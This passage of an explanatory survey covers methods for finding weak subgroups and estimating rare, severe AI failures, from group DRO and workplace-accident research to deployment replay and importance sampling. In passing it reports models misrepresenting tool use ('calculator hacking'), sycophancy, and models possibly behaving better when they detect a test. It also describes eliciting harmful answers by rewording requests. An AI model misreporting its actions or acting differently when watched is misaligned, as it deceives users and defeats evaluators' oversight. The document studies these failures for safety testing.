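Sagawa and colleagues tried this on three tasks where a model could take a misleading shortcut. In the first, most waterbirds appeared against water, so the model could use the background instead of the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photos showed waterbirds on land. In the second, the model had to recognise hair colour, and few of the blond people were men. In the third, it had to decide how two sentences were related, and pairs containing words such as "never" were usually contradictions.

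| Task | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst groups by 11 to 41 points, but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. In the hair colour task, blond men made up about 0.85% of the training photos. If they were the worst group under both methods and are equally common in use, group DRO would prevent about 35 errors on blond men in every 10,000 photos and cause about 235 on everyone else. It would reduce expected loss only if an error on a blond man did at least seven times as much harm as an error on anyone else. It's hard to imagine such a large difference in harm for hair colour,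 but easy to imagine one when an error leaves a collapsed lung untreated.

Changing the objective wasn't enough by itself. A large network can memorise its training examples, which brings every group's training error close to zero and leaves no worst group to improve. On the hair-colour task, a model that had memorised its training examples reached only 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, with either group DRO or ordinary training. The large gains came when the researchers also stopped training early or penalised large parameters, which kept the model from memorising everything.

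Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to suspect that the background of the bird photos matters before training starts. Later methods need fewer labels. Some focus on examples that are hard for the model, and others retrain only its last layer. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), these methods still typically assume that developers can identify the relevant subgroups, even though medical records are often incomplete.

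A program that discovers subgroups can supply the missing labels. Bissoto and colleagues noticed many pacemakers in one subgroup where the model did poorly, and used group DRO to improve the model on that subgroup without labelling pacemakers for training. On images with pacemakers, balanced accuracy (the average of the model's accuracy on patients with and without enlarged hearts) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. They had pacemaker labels for only 200 test images, so this gain could be due to chance.

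### Language models

Averages hide weak subgroups in language models too. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) tested a language model that compares other models' answers. With strict grading instructions, the model agreed with the benchmark's preferred answer 82% of the time on average across six types of task, but only 38% of the time on tasks about following precise instructions. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) examined 19 benchmarks and found that models' performance across subject areas was much more uneven on some benchmarks than on others. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that public leaderboards nevertheless rarely include scores for subgroups.

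Training for the worst group also works on language models, although the gains so far are smaller than those in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) divided training data by source, such as code, science questions and multilingual text. At each step, their method picks the source with the highest recent error, after adding a bonus for sources not used lately. In six experiments, accuracy on the worst source was 1.4 to 7.0 points higher than with equal sampling. Average accuracy rose in three experiments and fell by at most 1.5 points in the others. But this average counts every source equally, so a weak source may affect it more than it would in use.

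The weakest source changed often, on average 20 to 41 times per 1,000 training steps, depending on the type of training. A team that identified the weakest source once and kept training on it could soon be working on the wrong one. Zang and colleagues used models with at most 9 billion parameters and chose the sources in advance. Each source was much broader than a subgroup such as patients without chest drains.

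*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for labels by grouping problems by how often the model solves them. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the share of test problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 56.3% to 63.7%. Like the methods that look for low pass rates, this approach will count a request as easy if the model almost always handles it correctly, however serious the rare failures are.

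Finding subgroups is harder when a model writes free text, because it is often unclear what counts as an error. *BehaviorBox* (2025) therefore looks for kinds of text on which one model does better than another. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with clear answers, identifying toxic comments. A person judges whether selected errors belong to the same subgroup, and a program uses those judgements to sort the rest. For several subgroups, the program did well with only 2% to 10% of the available labels, although people had already defined the subgroups it was looking for.

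Any search through many possible subgroups, including EvalTree's, will find some that look weak by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes a way to check for this. The method takes a list of yes/no properties of the questions, such as whether a question is long, and compares the model's error rate with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes/no labels to see how large a gap chance alone can produce. A property that passes this comparison must also show a gap of at least 10 points, in the same direction, on a separate set of questions.

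They applied the check to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a test they designed, the model had to find the codes of projects in linked tables. Its error rate was 7.5% when this took one lookup and 65% when it took three, and the check confirmed the difference. On two public benchmarks, an older search program found groups with error rates of up to 57% and 93%, but the check confirmed none of the properties the researchers had listed. In a separate analysis of one benchmark, a gap of 36 points shrank to 5 on new questions.

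The check may have missed weak subgroups in those benchmarks, because the samples had only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations with samples of this size, it confirmed a real gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The gap had to be about 37 points on one benchmark and 47 on the other for the check to have an 80% chance of confirming it. A small team therefore has to choose between missing most moderate weaknesses and spending time on some that don't exist.

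### Subgroups that nobody has found

A team can't use these methods to confirm that it has found every dangerous subgroup. Domino missed 64% of the subgroups in its own tests, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers "a false sense of security". *CB-SLICE* (2026) presents a newer program that recovers subgroups much more reliably, beating one older method by up to 65 points on the bird photos. However, its tests could measure this only for subgroups that were already known.

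The subgroups in these tests are also much more common than many of the failures developers fear. Even the "rare" subgroups in Domino's tests made up 1% to 10% of their class, so Domino's success rate on much rarer ones is unknown.

A subgroup's share of a test set can also differ greatly from its share in practice. Only 20% of the collapsed lungs in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' test set were untreated, but a hospital that used the model to screen new arrivals might see mostly untreated ones. The AUC of 0.77 for untreated cases would then be a better guide than the average of 0.87. To estimate the expected loss, the hospital would have to count the untreated collapsed lungs in its own X-rays and find out how much harm a missed diagnosis does.

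## Severity ratings: whether common errors predict severe ones

A team that hasn't found its most dangerous failures might still prevent some of them by fixing common ones. Managers of factories, mines and building sites have relied on the same idea for almost a century. It works only if small and severe failures share causes, which researchers have studied for much longer in workplaces than in AI systems.

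### Heinrich's ratio

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), the safety pioneer H. W. Heinrich estimated that of every 330 accidents at work, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. He also believed that all three kinds mostly have the same causes, and that minor injuries therefore hold "the most valuable clues".

Many managers concluded from Heinrich's model that reducing minor accidents would reduce deaths in proportion. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* quotes Taubitz, a former safety director of General Motors, who encountered this belief in the late 1980s. He and his colleagues had noticed that the causes of workers' deaths had nothing to do with sprains and strains, but they had difficulty convincing senior managers who trusted the model.

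A ratio alone can't justify the managers' conclusion. The imaginary office assistant makes 600 formatting errors for every deletion of customer data, but halving the formatting errors would reduce deletions only if the two kinds of failure had a common cause and the fix acted on that cause.

Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, found that Heinrich changed what the ratio described from one edition of his book to the next. In the first edition, all 330 accidents had the same cause. In the second they were "of the same kind", and in the third they also involved the same person. Heinrich never explained the changes, and nobody has found his data. Manuele doubts that he had enough, because few companies kept files on accidents that hurt nobody. In Manuele's example, a construction worker who backs into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor would, by Heinrich's ratio, have a 10 in 11 chance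 of escaping unhurt.

Heinrich's ratio also has little to do with deaths. He counted an injury as major if someone reported it to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, and as minor if it was a scratch or bruise that needed only first aid. By his own account, most major injuries weren't even fractures.

### Evidence that severe injuries have different causes

Deaths at work do not always fall in proportion to minor injuries. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* reports that recordable injuries in the United States fell from 8.5 per 200,000 working hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, the year that deaths at work reached an eight-year high of 5,190. The death figure is a count, not a rate, so it also depends on how many people were working. But *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things...* (2024) compares rates, and reports that in the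 construction industry from 2010 to 2021 the rate of nonfatal injuries fell while the death rate levelled off.

Insurance claims also fell unevenly from 1999 to 2003, according to figures Manuele cites. Claims of $10,000 to $50,000 fell about a third as much as claims under $2,000, and claims above $50,000 fell about a fifth as much. The large claims still fell, so the figures are consistent with shared causes having a smaller effect on large claims than on small ones.

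One explanation is that most small accidents were unlikely to become serious. Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities*, analysed records from six large companies and found that about 80% of the less serious injuries had little potential to be worse. Krause accepts that severe injuries are rarer than minor ones, as Heinrich's triangle describes, but not that the triangle can predict deaths. He notes that injury rates had been low or improving before several disasters, including the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. A safety consultancy produced the study, and seven of its client companies sponsored it.

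The construction study directly examined the causes of 38 incidents: 13 serious or fatal injuries, 13 minor ones, and 12 near misses that could have been serious. A panel of safety experts, who didn't know how each incident had ended, judged whether each of seven factors was present. A direct control, meaning a safeguard that works even if somebody makes a mistake, was missing in all the serious cases but only 8% of the minor ones. The work plan was missing or ignored in 92% of the serious cases and 23% of the minor ones. The other five factors, such as growing too comfortable with a risk, showed no significant difference.

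Some of this result comes from how the researchers defined their groups. They counted an injury as minor only if it involved less than 500 joules of energy. This excludes a bruise from a falling beam that just misses a worker's head, although that accident would probably have the same causes as a fatal one. They also defined a potentially serious near miss as one with more than 1,500 joules (roughly a person falling two metres) and no direct control, so every case in that group lacked a direct control by definition. With only 13 cases in each injury group, the study could also have missed real differences in the other factors.

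### Evidence for shared causes

The best evidence for Heinrich's safety triangle comes from American mines, which must report their accidents to the government. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether a mine with more incidents in one year was more likely to have a death the next. The table shows how much each additional incident multiplied the odds of a death.

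| Incident in the previous year | On its own | Adjusted for hours worked and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable incident without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Without adjustment, every kind of mine incident predicted deaths, but larger mines have more incidents of every kind, including fatal ones. After Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and for the other kinds of incident, ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths, while disabling injuries and incidents in which nobody was hurt still did. The no-injury result is plausible because the incidents that mines must report even when nobody is hurt include roof falls, explosions and failures of hoisting equipment, which could easily have killed someone.

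A follow-up, *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), also concludes, with important caveats, that less severe incidents can predict deaths at the same mine. Neither result proves that preventing less severe incidents would prevent deaths. A badly run mine may have more of both, and better gloves would reduce cut fingers without making the roof safer.

Two railway studies compared the causes of incidents instead of their counts. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (2002), a doctoral thesis, coded 240 incidents for 21 possible causes. Only three causes (training, procedures, and errors from lack of knowledge) differed significantly between injuries, damage and near misses, and chance alone would produce about one such difference. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses among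 Dutch trains that had passed a stop signal.

These findings are compatible with the construction study if accidents share causes mostly when they involve the same type of hazard. A train that passes a stop signal may hit another train or stop in time, and the driver's mistake can be the same in both cases. A sprained ankle and a fall from a roof have much less in common. The construction study also cites Bellamy (2015), which compared fatal and nonfatal accidents involving the same hazard and found the same causes in different proportions. For example, ventilation had failed in 36% of fatal explosions and 13% of nonfatal ones. Even Manuele accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones when they involve a powerful source of energy, such as heavy vehicles or electricity.

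### How severe are language models' errors?

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested whether language models with similar error rates make equally severe errors. A language model wrote the test's 10,000 factual questions, which cover eight subjects, including law, finance and biology. The questions range from easy ones to ones designed to elicit made-up answers. Wang gave them to 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

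Other language models graded each answer from 0 (correct) to 4, in steps of 0.5. A slight, unimportant error in a date scores 0.5, and the wrong year for a major event scores 2. An answer whose central claim is false scores 3, and one that confidently invents a law or a court case scores 4. The scale measures how misleading an answer is, not the consequences of relying on it, so an answer that cites a nonexistent novel could score 4 and one that gives the wrong drug dose could score 2.

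Wang summarised each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ *N*(*m*) = *a* − *b* × *m*,

where *N*(*m*) is the number of errors with a severity of at least *m*, and *a* sets the overall number. Each extra point of severity divides the number of errors by 10^*b*. If the slope *b* is 1, a tenth as many errors reach severity 3 as reach severity 2. A small *b* means that the numbers fall slowly, so more of the errors are severe. Wang estimated it as

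*b* = 0.434 ÷ (average severity − cut-off + 0.25),

using only errors at or above a cut-off, which a program chose separately for each model.

The paper's main example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both got 58.6% of questions wrong. DeepSeek's slope was 0.655 and Ministral's was 1.122. By the formula, DeepSeek's errors become 4.5 times rarer with each extra point of severity and Ministral's become 13 times rarer, so DeepSeek should be much more prone to severe errors. The paper's counts, from an earlier set of 4,000 questions, don't support this.

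| Severity of at least | DeepSeek-V3.2, errors per million questions | Ministral-14B, errors per million questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2.0 | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| 2.5 | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3.0 | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 | 501 | 752 |

The two models tie at severity 3, and Ministral makes more errors at every other level. The slopes are misleading because they cover different parts of the scale. In the results for all 10,000 questions, the cut-off was 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral. When Wang also used 0.5 for Ministral, its slope was 0.534, lower than DeepSeek's.

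Other pairs in the same data are better evidence for Wang's point. Mistral Medium 3 and Qwen3-Next-80B had similar error rates (58.9% and 59.2%), but Mistral made 7,574 errors per million with a severity of at least 3, while Qwen made 3,252. In the actual test, that was about 30 answers for Mistral and 13 for Qwen. A developer who compared only error rates would have considered these models equally good.

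### Different errors at different severities

Three people also sorted 519 of the errors by how they arose. Among errors with a severity of 0.5 to 1, 71% were retrieval mistakes, in which the model gets an existing fact wrong, and none were fabrications. Among those with a severity of 2 to 4, only 14% were retrieval mistakes and 39% were fabrications. Removing only the retrieval mistakes would therefore eliminate most of the mild errors but only about one in seven of the severe ones.

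The scale partly guarantees this result, because Wang reserved scores of 3.5 and 4 for fabrications, so it is weaker evidence against shared causes than it looks. The same fix might also work for both kinds of error. For example, a model may invent a fact because it can't recall the real one, in which case a search tool could reduce both. *ERRORQUAKE* can't settle this, because Wang didn't try to fix any of the models.

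Wang tested whether small errors predict severe ones. He fitted the slope to each model's errors on the two easiest levels of question, then used it to predict how many errors of severity 3 or more the model would make on the two hardest. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the models was 0.44, below the 0.75 he had set in advance as the threshold for success. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the true number for 4 of the 21 models and too low for the other 17.

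The slopes hardly differed, averaging 0.92 on easy questions and 0.96 on hard ones, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. No one could have predicted this increase from the easy questions alone. A team that tests its product mainly on routine requests could likewise underestimate how many severe failures will occur when users ask for something difficult.

### How far to trust *ERRORQUAKE*

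Wang is the study's only author, and the study relies heavily on automated judges that often disagreed. Agreement between two judges on the same answer was 0.374, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 between two people. Averaging two judges' scores raised their reliability to 0.545. In a manual check of 340 answers that the judges had scored 2, a third were correct or only trivially wrong. In a separate trial with 100 answers, the judges rated about five times as many answers severe as a person did, so the counts per million are probably much too high.

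Wang's main result is that 85 of the 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different slopes. He attributes this figure to human ratings, but the human study he describes covers 519 answers from 15 models, about 35 for each. Fifteen models make only 105 pairs, and 35 answers are too few to estimate a slope with any precision. Wang also mentions human scores for 186,521 answers, but the appendix he cites for them contains only results from the automated judges. The judges' scores alone give 31 pairs, which is the safer figure.

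The slopes are also sensitive to small choices in the analysis. When Wang merged the nine scores into five, the new ranking of the models correlated at only 0.16 with the original. He reports that larger models tend to have smaller slopes, with a correlation of −0.56 among the 14 models that use all their parameters for every answer. With a cut-off of 1.5 for every model, that correlation becomes +0.84. A developer choosing between models would do better to compare the counts. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 made 62,742 errors of severity 3 or more per million and the 27-billion-parameter version made 5,801, although their slopes are almost identical.

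### Grading errors by harm to patients

Doctors have more practice at grading harm. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated wrong treatment advice on the World Health Organization's scale, which has five classes: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Such scales were designed for harm that has already happened. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) contrasts them with a scale by Dean and Barber, which rates the potential harm of a medication error when the patient's outcome is unknown. Tests of medical AI usually have to rate potential harm too, because no patient has followed the advice.

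In these tests, the mildest errors aren't always the most common. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) rated 29% of 93 reasoning errors as low severity, 60% as medium, 11% as high and none as critical. This may be because reviewers overlook trivial errors or don't record them. Whatever the reason, a team can't estimate the number of severe errors from its count of small ones by assuming a fixed ratio.

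In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, while doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37%. Most of the models' potentially severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test, so a developer who counted only false statements would miss them.

Fixing false or harmful statements may not help with omissions. *IatroBench* (2026) scored harm from statements and harm from omissions separately for six models. On average, GPT-5.2 scored lower than Anthropic's Opus for harm from statements (0.09 against 0.16) but higher for harm from omissions (1.13 against 0.79). Opus also did the scoring, so the comparison may favour it, but all six models scored worse on omissions than on statements. A safety measure that makes a model more cautious could reduce harmful statements while increasing harmful omissions.

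One medical experiment supports the idea that a general improvement also reduces severe errors. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) had groups of models discuss each eye case before answering. For the best commercial models, this lowered the share of harmful answers from 33% to about 19%. Across all the models, 12.5% of the groups' harmful answers were severe, compared with 15.1% for models working alone. Since the severe share stayed about the same while the total fell, severe answers must have fallen roughly in proportion. But the groups gave only six severe answers, so the true severe share could be anywhere from about 5% to 25%. The reviewers also agreed only modestly on severity (Cohen's kappa of 0.37).

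Replacing the reviewers with a language model could introduce different errors. In one condition of *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people rated colour errors an average of 20 points lower than the type of error used as a baseline. GPT-4o rated them 2 points higher than the baseline, a difference that could be due to chance. A team that used GPT-4o's ratings to set priorities would have treated the two types as equally important, although people rated them differently.

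Severity scores can still be very useful when they match people's judgments. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) studied programs that convert images of text into characters. Developers usually measure these programs by the share of characters they get wrong, which counts a wrong digit in a price the same as a missing comma. The study compared ways of choosing which errors to check first, in three languages. The top 10% of errors by severity score contained 81% to 92% as much damage as the 10% that readers rated worst. Ranking errors by the usual measure captured only 29% to 55%.

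### When fixing common errors prevents severe ones

Suppose one cause is behind a share *q* of severe failures, and a fix prevents a fraction *r* of the failures from that cause. If the fix works equally well on mild and severe cases, severe failures fall by a fraction *q* × *r*. In the earlier example, four of the office assistant's ten monthly deletions happened because it misread a request, so *q* is 0.4. A fix that halves misreading would prevent two deletions a month, or 20%. Formatting errors caused none of the deletions, so their *q* is zero and fixing them would not prevent any.

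Fixing common failures first protects users best when the severity of each failure is a matter of chance. The company in the example can restore its data after 90% of deletions. If the assistant deletes records for reasons unrelated to whether a backup exists, halving all deletions will also halve the permanent ones. Recoverable deletions are then good evidence about the risk of permanent ones, just as trains stopping just past a signal are good evidence about the risk of collisions.

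The severity of a mistake can also depend on what the assistant is able to do. If it misreads "remove Smith from the list" while drafting an email, the user gets a bad email. If it makes the same mistake with permission to edit the database, the company may lose a customer's records. Reading requests more accurately would help in both cases, but the database case could also use a direct control like those missing from the serious construction accidents. For example, the developers could block the deletion of any record that has no backup, which would work even when the assistant misreads the request.

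A fix can also work only on the mild cases. If the developers add a check that covers only requests to change a single record, the error rate may fall sharply, but a mistaken request that changes 5,000 records at once would still go through. The expected loss might therefore hardly change.

To estimate *q*, a team can trace the causes of its known severe failures and count how many the proposed fix would have stopped. Ten deletions are a small sample, so if four of them came from misreading, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The team can add near misses, such as attempts to delete the wrong record that failed because the assistant lacked permission. These are probably more common than actual deletions, and they are much better evidence than formatting errors because they involve the same dangerous action.

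## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

A team can trace the causes of a severe failure only after it has seen one, and the rarer the failure, the more traces the team has to read to find it. If a category makes up a share *p* of failures, a random sample of *n* failures contains none of that category with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Deletions are 0.1% of the office assistant's failures, so someone who reads 100 failures has a 9.5% chance of finding one. Reading 1,000 raises the chance to 63%, and reading about 3,000 raises it to 95%. At 20 minutes per trace, roughly what Barke and colleagues measured, reading 3,000 would take 1,000 hours.

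This is a problem for the advice to read until nothing new appears. The rarest of the assistant's three common categories, misread requests, makes up 9.9% of failures, so a reader will usually have seen all three within 30 failures. If the team stops once 50 failures in a row add no new category, it will miss the deletions more than 90% of the time. Even if it waits for 1,000 in a row, it will miss them more than a third of the time. The advice is still good for finding common categories.

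### The rule of three

If a team never sees a certain type of failure in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*. This "rule of three" comes from the same formula, because (1 − *p*)^*n* is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could be as high as 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three million trials without a failure.

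A sample of 100 failures can reveal little about priorities. By the same rule, if none of the 100 is a deletion, deletions could still make up 3% of failures, or 300 a month. Their expected loss would then be 3 million, compared with 30,900 for the other three categories together. To show that deletions have a lower expected loss than wrong figures, the team would have to rule out more than 1.5 deletions a month. That would take two months' worth of failures, or 20,000, without a deletion. Nobody is likely to read that many, but a team that already suspects deletions can have a program search every trace for the command that deletes a record, and read only the traces that contain it.

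The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the testers recognise every failure. If they notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. If the 3,000 trials are 30 requests run 100 times each, they are weak evidence about any other request.

Measuring a failure rate takes many more trials than finding one failure. To bring the standard error down to a tenth of the rate, a team needs about 100/*p* trials, where *p* is the rate. That is a million trials for a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 100 billion trials for an event with a probability of one in a billion.

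### Replaying real conversations

A company with many users can run a very large number of realistic trials by reusing old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this before releasing a model. The researchers take a user's conversation with an older model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. Because the researchers pick the messages at random, the share of bad replies forecasts how often the new model will misbehave in use.

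OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. After each release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations to compare their forecasts with what happened. The median error was a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts beat the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model in only 11 of 20 categories. They did better in categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating that assumption in 8 of 11.

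The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest forecasting errors to differences between the replay and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

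Replays are also hard for a model to recognise as tests, which is useful because a model may behave better than usual when it detects a test. GPT-5.2 classified nearly all conventional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations, close to the 5.4% for real conversations.

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because an unreleased model with access to live records could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, using the original session, a copy of the code and a database of past responses. When a third model had to tell real endings from simulated ones, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. The office assistant's developers could test deletions in a similar way without risking any customer's data.

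Even so, OpenAI says replay can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour is harder still, because somebody has to notice it. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed they would notice any that appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could be 95% confident only of catching those that occur in at least one in 35,000 replies.

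*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure just below the audit's limit would happen about 70,000 times a day. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only a 9.5% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

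### Forecasting from the worst test queries

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one tomorrow. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a particular behaviour its elicitation probability. Two queries may both get safe answers in a test even if the probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 100 for one and 1 in a billion for the other. A developer who measures these probabilities can identify the riskier query.

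Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a product with many users will receive worse queries than any in a small test. Jones and colleagues forecast how much worse, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query, and convert it to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*). A higher probability gives a higher score.
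2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries scoring above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*.
3. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n* to predict the highest score among *n* queries.

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 1,000. If we extend the line through these points, the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 1 in 180, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 50. A developer could therefore expect unsafe answers in a large deployment even if every answer in the test was safe.

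Jones and colleagues tried this with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 2024 versions of Anthropic's Claude. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

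Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a program can calculate without generating any answers. This measure misses answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

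The method depends on ten queries, so one unusual query can change the forecast. It also assumes that future queries will resemble those in the test. This assumption could fail if attackers learn from unsuccessful attempts, or if users give a more capable model new kinds of work. The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test, and a forecast for billions of queries would have to extend the line much further.

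### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a test can miss when it collects only one answer per query. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from a public safety test called StrongREJECT, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. They first collected one answer to each request by always taking the model's most likely next word. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request and used a judge model to classify which were harmful.

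| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request would have found one harmful answer from Olmo-3-7B, although 56 of the requests could produce one. With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 it responded harmfully to more. A developer who relied on the shorter test could have chosen the model that was riskier at scale.

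The last column counts a request the same whether the model answered it harmfully once or 5,000 times, so it isn't a failure rate. It is also very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer even if the model never answered harmfully. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on its answers. Still, someone should read a sample of the flagged answers before relying on the exact percentages.

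### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is too expensive for routine testing. Importance sampling gets by with fewer by using an altered version of the model that fails more often. The tester samples answers from the altered version and then gives each harmful answer a weight, to correct for how much more likely the alteration made it. If the original model gives answer *x* with probability *p*(*x*) and the altered version gives it with probability *q*(*x*), the estimate from *k* answers is

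(1/*k*) × Σᵢ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ) ÷ *q*(*x*ᵢ),

where *h*(*x*) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times, and the altered version makes every harmful answer 5,000 times as likely, so that half its answers are harmful. Of 500 answers from the altered version, about 250 will be harmful, and each gets a weight of 1/5,000. The estimated rate for the original model is therefore 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. A tester who sampled 500 answers from the original model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

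Angell and colleagues created their altered versions by adjusting the models' internal calculations, and kept each version close enough to its original for the weights to stay stable. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for made-up facts and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and it saved the most samples where failures were rarest.

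Ordinary sampling can't check the smallest estimates, though. Ten harmful answers in a sample of 10,000 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If the true rate were one in a million, a sample of that size would usually contain no harmful answers.

In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues used the method with about 1,000 samples per estimate. The estimates were 31% too low for disinformation requests and 44% too low for hate and harassment requests. For requests about illegal goods, the estimate was more than double the reference rate (0.57% against 0.25%). Errors of this size wouldn't matter much to a team choosing between categories whose expected losses differ by a factor of ten, but they would matter more to one checking whether it had met a strict limit.

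The wording of a request can make a much bigger difference. Angell and colleagues used another model to rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore not predict how often the model will answer harmfully when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

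Estimates for many wordings are more useful. The researchers used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were fairly accurate. But they split the requests at random, so both groups could include wordings of the same request. Predicting the risk from a new request would probably be harder.

All five models were small, and the researchers tested only single replies, not long tasks with tools. The method also needs access to a model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have.

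### Ways of failing that the altered model misses

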